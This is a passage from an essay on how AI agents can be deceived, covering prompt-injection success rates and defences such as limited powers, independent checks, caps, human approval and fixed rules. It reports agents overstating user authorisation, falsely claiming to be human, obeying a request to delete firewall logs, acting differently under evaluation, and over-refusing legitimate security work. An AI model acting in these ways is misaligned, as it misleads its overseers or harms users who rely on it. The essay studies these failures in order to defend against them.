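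The number of attempts matters as much as the model. If each attempt on Opus 4.5 had an independent 4.7% chance of success, about 99% of attackers would succeed within 100 attempts. The actual figure was 63%, which suggests that some tasks resist repeated attacks while others fail quickly. An attacker who can find the weak tasks will do better than average. Even with a 2.0% success rate over 15 attempts, an attacker who made 15 attempts on each of 1,000 agents could expect to hijack about 20, if the attacks were as good as the testers'.

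Zero successful attacks in 129 scenarios is an impressive result, but it does not show that there is no risk. If the scenarios were a random sample, a true attack success rate of 2.3% would still produce no successes about one time in twenty. Real attackers don't choose their methods at random, so the true risk could be higher.

Results also depend on how the attack reaches the model. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports low failure rates for direct attacks in chat and higher ones for attacks that arrive through tools or outside content. The higher rates matter more for agents, which spend much of their time reading outside content. A review of a September system card, *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, describes Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 as more resistant to these indirect attacks, but identifies a relative weakness for accepting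 unverifiable claims of authorisation. A model that has become better at ignoring injected instructions can therefore still be deceived by a claim that someone in charge approved them.

#### Whether anyone can eliminate it

David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, doubts in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that developers can ever fully prevent prompt injection. SQL injection is an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a command to the site's database. Programmers can stop it completely because a database can handle commands and data separately. A language model has no such division, since it treats everything it reads as text from which to predict the next token.

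OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". In June 2026 a researcher from OWASP, a software security organisation, called it an "unresolved problem" (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*).

The zero attack success rate against Opus 5 doesn't contradict these views, which are about whether security can be guaranteed. The test measured how often particular attacks worked, and a better attack could change the result, as has happened with many defences of image classifiers. But the lack of a built-in separation between commands and data doesn't prove that failures must remain common. People also receive instructions and information through the same senses, and most office workers would not resign because a stranger emailed them an instruction to do so. Some people do fall for scams, which is why companies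 don't give one employee full control of the bank account. As attack success rates fall, whether prompt injection can be eliminated matters less than whether the remaining risk is acceptable for a particular job. A 1% risk may be acceptable for an agent that looks up recipes but not for one that moves a company's savings.

### Policies and what they cost

#### Separating instructions from data

Developers can try to detect injected instructions, train the model to prioritise its owner's instructions, or mark which parts of the input are only data. David C thinks these methods help but cannot create a firm boundary inside the model. Detection is especially difficult when the attack resembles ordinary persuasion. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) says filters usually miss fully developed attacks, because recognising them is as hard as recognising a lie, often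 without the necessary context. One such attack, which outside researchers reported in 2025, worked on ChatGPT in half the tests.

A firmer approach is to restrict what the agent can do. David C recommends a rule that while an agent reads someone's text, it has only the powers that person would have. While it reads a stranger's email, it can't open the customer database, because the stranger couldn't. Ordinary software enforces the limit, so nothing written in the email can override it. According to The Record, the rule's author acknowledged that it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents". For example, an assistant that pays the invoices in someone's inbox has to read strangers' emails and spend money, but the rule would prevent it from spending money while it reads them.

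Developers can recover some of this usefulness by dividing the work. One model with no other powers could copy the supplier's name, the amount and the order number into a form, and ordinary software could pay if these details matched an order on file. Instructions in the email then can't control the software, but a fraudster who knows about a real order can still send a false invoice for it, so the agent still has to judge whether an invoice is genuine.

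#### Checking through a channel the other party does not control

If an email says that a supplier has changed its bank account, the agent can check by calling the number in the company's own records, not the number in the email. Suppose such a call confirms 98% of honest senders and 2% of fraudsters. In the earlier example, 90 fraudsters and 1,980 honest senders showed the reassuring sign. The calls would confirm about 2 of these fraudsters and 1,940 of the honest senders, so the probability of fraud among confirmed senders would be about 0.09%, down from 4.3% before the calls. This would take 2,070 calls and delay everyone, and about 40 honest people would fail the check, perhaps because they changed their phone number.

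The check has to be independent. When Claudius asked its chief executive to approve a discount, the request went to another copy of the same model, which usually said yes. Asking the employees themselves would have exposed the false claim about the vote. An agent's own records may not help. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by six security agencies in five countries, describes an imagined purchasing agent that other agents trust. An attacker takes over a minor tool the agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out the actions.

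Anthropic found that one of its most effective changes to the shop was making Claudius look up prices and delivery times before answering. Prices rose and waits grew longer, but both became more realistic. The rule also protected the shop from customers' honest mistakes, and the agent did not have to decide whether anyone was lying.

#### Limiting what one error can cost

OpenAI compares an agent to a customer service worker who can hand out refunds and gift cards. The employer expects customers to sometimes mislead the worker, so its software limits how much each customer can receive. OpenAI applies the same idea to private information. If ChatGPT is about to send something it learned in a conversation to a third party, separate software either asks the user to confirm or blocks the transfer.

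If the lamp shop caps each immediate refund at $50, the 90 fraudsters who copy the reassuring sign can take at most $4,500, while serving the 1,980 honest senders without checking their claims is worth $9,900. The shop comes out ahead without identifying any fraudsters. But if each fraudster can open ten accounts, the possible loss grows to $45,000, so the shop also needs a limit on total refunds per day. The $50 cap also means that honest customers with expensive lamps will have to wait while the shop checks their claims.

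Caps work well for money because a loss of $50 is much less serious than a loss of $5,000. They work less well for a password or a medical diagnosis, where one leak can do all the damage. For such cases the six agencies give stricter advice, saying that organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never give them unrestricted access. In a later passage quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, they put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency. Many organisations will find this too restrictive, since agents are most valuable where they can do important work, but it is sensible to begin with actions that someone can undo.

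#### Asking a person

The agencies want a person to approve any action where an error could do serious harm, such as deleting critical records. OpenAI's browser agent asks its user to confirm before it makes a purchase or sends an email. A person may also know things the agent doesn't. In the second phase of Project Vend, both shop agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions months in advance. An employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts, and the agents cancelled the plan.

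But people's attention is limited. If an agent asks for 200 approvals a day and each takes 30 seconds to read properly, its owner has to spend an hour and 40 minutes on them, and most people will soon start clicking "yes" without reading. Agents that ask about everything may therefore get less supervision than agents that ask only about unusual or irreversible actions. Anthropic's *Project Deal* tried the opposite extreme. Its agents bought and sold goods for employees without consulting them about any deal, which took none of the employees' attention but left nobody to notice a bad trade.

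An owner asked to approve an action may also see only what the agent chooses to show. An agent deceived by a false invoice will probably ask, "Pay the usual supplier $4,000?" The owner is more likely to notice the problem if the request includes the original email and the new account number.

#### Keeping some rules fixed against clever argument

It can be rational to refuse an action even when you can't find a flaw in the argument for it, because deceivers choose arguments that are hard to refute. Persuasiveness, like any other signal, can be faked. Suppose 1,000 people ask an agent to make an exception to the rule that customer records stay inside the company, and 10 of them have a good reason. If the agent recognises 9 of those 10 but also accepts bad arguments from 10% of the other 990, it will make 9 justified exceptions and 99 unjustified ones. It judges 90% of the requests correctly,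 yet eleven out of twelve exceptions are mistakes. The ratio gets worse if people can keep rewording their requests.

The agent should therefore be able to say that it finds an argument interesting and can't answer it, but still won't send the records. It can pass the request to a person who has the authority to make exceptions and more time to check. This is worse for the 10 people with good reasons, some of whom may be in a hurry.

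That drawback is a reason to have few fixed rules and to reserve them for actions that are easy to recognise and hard to undo. A fixed rule against discounts would be silly, because shops sometimes have good reasons to offer them and a bad discount costs little. In one of the six agencies' examples, a malicious insider asks an agent with broad powers to install a security update and delete the firewall's logs, and the agent does both. A rule that only certain staff can order the deletion of logs would prevent this, however harmless the request sounded. Software outside the model should enforce the rule, because an attacker can use other text to try to outweigh an instruction given to the model.

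### Suspicion and honest users

Scale is one reason for an agent to be suspicious. As with automated weapons, a trick that deceives one copy of an agent may deceive them all, and a fraudster can make thousands of attempts at almost no cost. If a company's agent believes everyone, the company will attract more fraudsters, and honest customers will eventually pay for the fraud through higher prices.

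But a suspicious agent will mostly suspect honest people. In the example where fraudsters copied the reassuring sign, refusing everyone who shows it would stop 90 fraudsters and turn away 1,980 honest senders. For each fraudster stopped, 22 honest people would lose their refund or order. People who have lost their phone or can't describe their problem clearly will find it hardest to recover from a mistaken refusal.

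Developers face this trade-off when they train models. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that, in coding tests related to cybersecurity, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than its predecessor but also refused more legitimate ones. A request to find the security flaws in a program may come from the program's owner or from an attacker, and the program looks the same in both cases.

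An agent can reduce the harm by responding proportionately. It has options between obeying and refusing, such as asking for a document, offering a smaller refund, or doing the safe part of a task while someone checks the rest. It also doesn't need to accuse anyone. Telling a customer "We confirm all changes of bank details by phone" delays them by a few minutes, but they may never come back if told "Your message appears to be fraudulent". Claudius could have asked Andon Labs to confirm Sarah's identity without threatening to end the relationship.

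### Signals to honour and signals never to fake

Agents can also use the test that helped explain the line between ruses and perfidy, which is to ask who would be hurt if people began to abuse a signal and agents stopped responding to it.

If someone truthfully tells an agent that a life is in danger, ignoring the message could be disastrous. Suppose that helping a person in real danger does 1,000 times as much good as responding to a false report does harm. By the same calculation as for the patrol that sees raised hands, the agent should respond unless more than 99.9% of such messages are false. It can respond without granting every request that comes with the message. For example, it can immediately give the number of the emergency services but refuse to reveal where somebody's former wife lives.

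An agent should also pause when it is ordered to stop, even before it has established who sent the order. Pausing for a false order usually wastes some time, but ignoring a genuine one may cause irreversible damage. A competitor could exploit this by sending false orders repeatedly, so the agent should check with its owner during the pause and ignore a sender whose orders have proved false. Some tasks, such as controlling a hospital ventilator, can't safely pause, and their owners need a more secure stop signal from the beginning.

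The test also identifies signals that an agent should never fake. It should not claim an approval that nobody gave, because a company that can't trust its agents' reports of approval has to check every action or stop using them. According to the review of Mythos 5.1, the model sometimes overstated what its user had authorised to finish a task. Nor should an agent say that it has stopped when it hasn't, alter the records that people use to supervise it, or invent an emergency. A defensive agent that learned to pose as the Red Cross would do similar damage to hospitals and aid workers. These prohibitions should apply without proof of harm in the particular case, as does the ban on misusing the Red Cross emblem in Article 38 of Additional Protocol I.

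An agent should also not claim to be a person when someone sincerely wants to know. In the first phase of Project Vend, the AI agent Claudius told customers that it would deliver their goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie, apparently out of confusion rather than an intent to mislead. But if agents routinely claimed to be people, everyone would have reason to doubt any stranger who wrote to them, and most of the strangers harmed by that doubt would be human.

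Some deception passes the test. A security agent can set up a decoy database for intruders because it misleads only people who have broken in. An agent bargaining for a car can keep private the highest price its owner would pay, since this isn't a lie and sellers expect it.

#### Where the analogy fails

The law of war generally permits deception because the two sides are already permitted to kill each other. An agent has no such permission towards its customers, who are not its enemies. Misinformation is a lawful ruse in war, but an agent that gives buyers false information about a car's accident history is cheating them. The ban on perfidy can therefore help identify the worst lies an agent could tell, but it is far too lenient to be a complete standard. An agent should normally be honest with the people it serves and trades with.

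A soldier can also often tell which side someone is on, but an agent usually can't. Suppose an agent decided to deceive suspected fraudsters, perhaps by falsely telling them that a refund was on its way. If it did this to everyone who showed the copied sign, it would lie to 22 honest customers for every fraudster. Checks and limits are better because they do little harm when the suspicion is wrong.

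Many people who mislead an agent are not serious adversaries. The employees who talked Claudius out of its tungsten cubes were having fun and helping their company find faults. A customer who exaggerates his disappointment to get a discount may still be truthful about his address and his peanut allergy. Like the job candidate who learned one subject and crammed another, he takes a different stance from one claim to the next. An agent that catches him in one lie should be more careful about his other claims for money, but it should still believe him about the allergy.

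### When an agent suspects a test

Developers test agents in invented situations, so an agent may have good reason to think that a customer or an emergency isn't real. The six agencies warn that agents may behave differently when they appear to be under evaluation, even if they aren't. An agent that behaves well only in tests is itself a deceptive subject, and the developer learns almost nothing from its good results.

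The simplest policy for an agent that suspects it is being tested is to act as if the consequences were real. Suppose an agent is 95% sure that a request to delete a company's files is only a test, and that deleting real files would do $100,000 of damage. Complying would cause an expected loss of $5,000, and there is little to gain if the files are fake. The policy also protects the agent against attackers, who could otherwise make it less careful by persuading it that nothing was real.

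The agent can tell its owner that the situation looks artificial and explain why, which may help the developer build a better test. In the first phase of Project Vend, Claudius noticed some oddities in its set-up, such as using Slack when its instructions had mentioned email, but the money and the customers were real.
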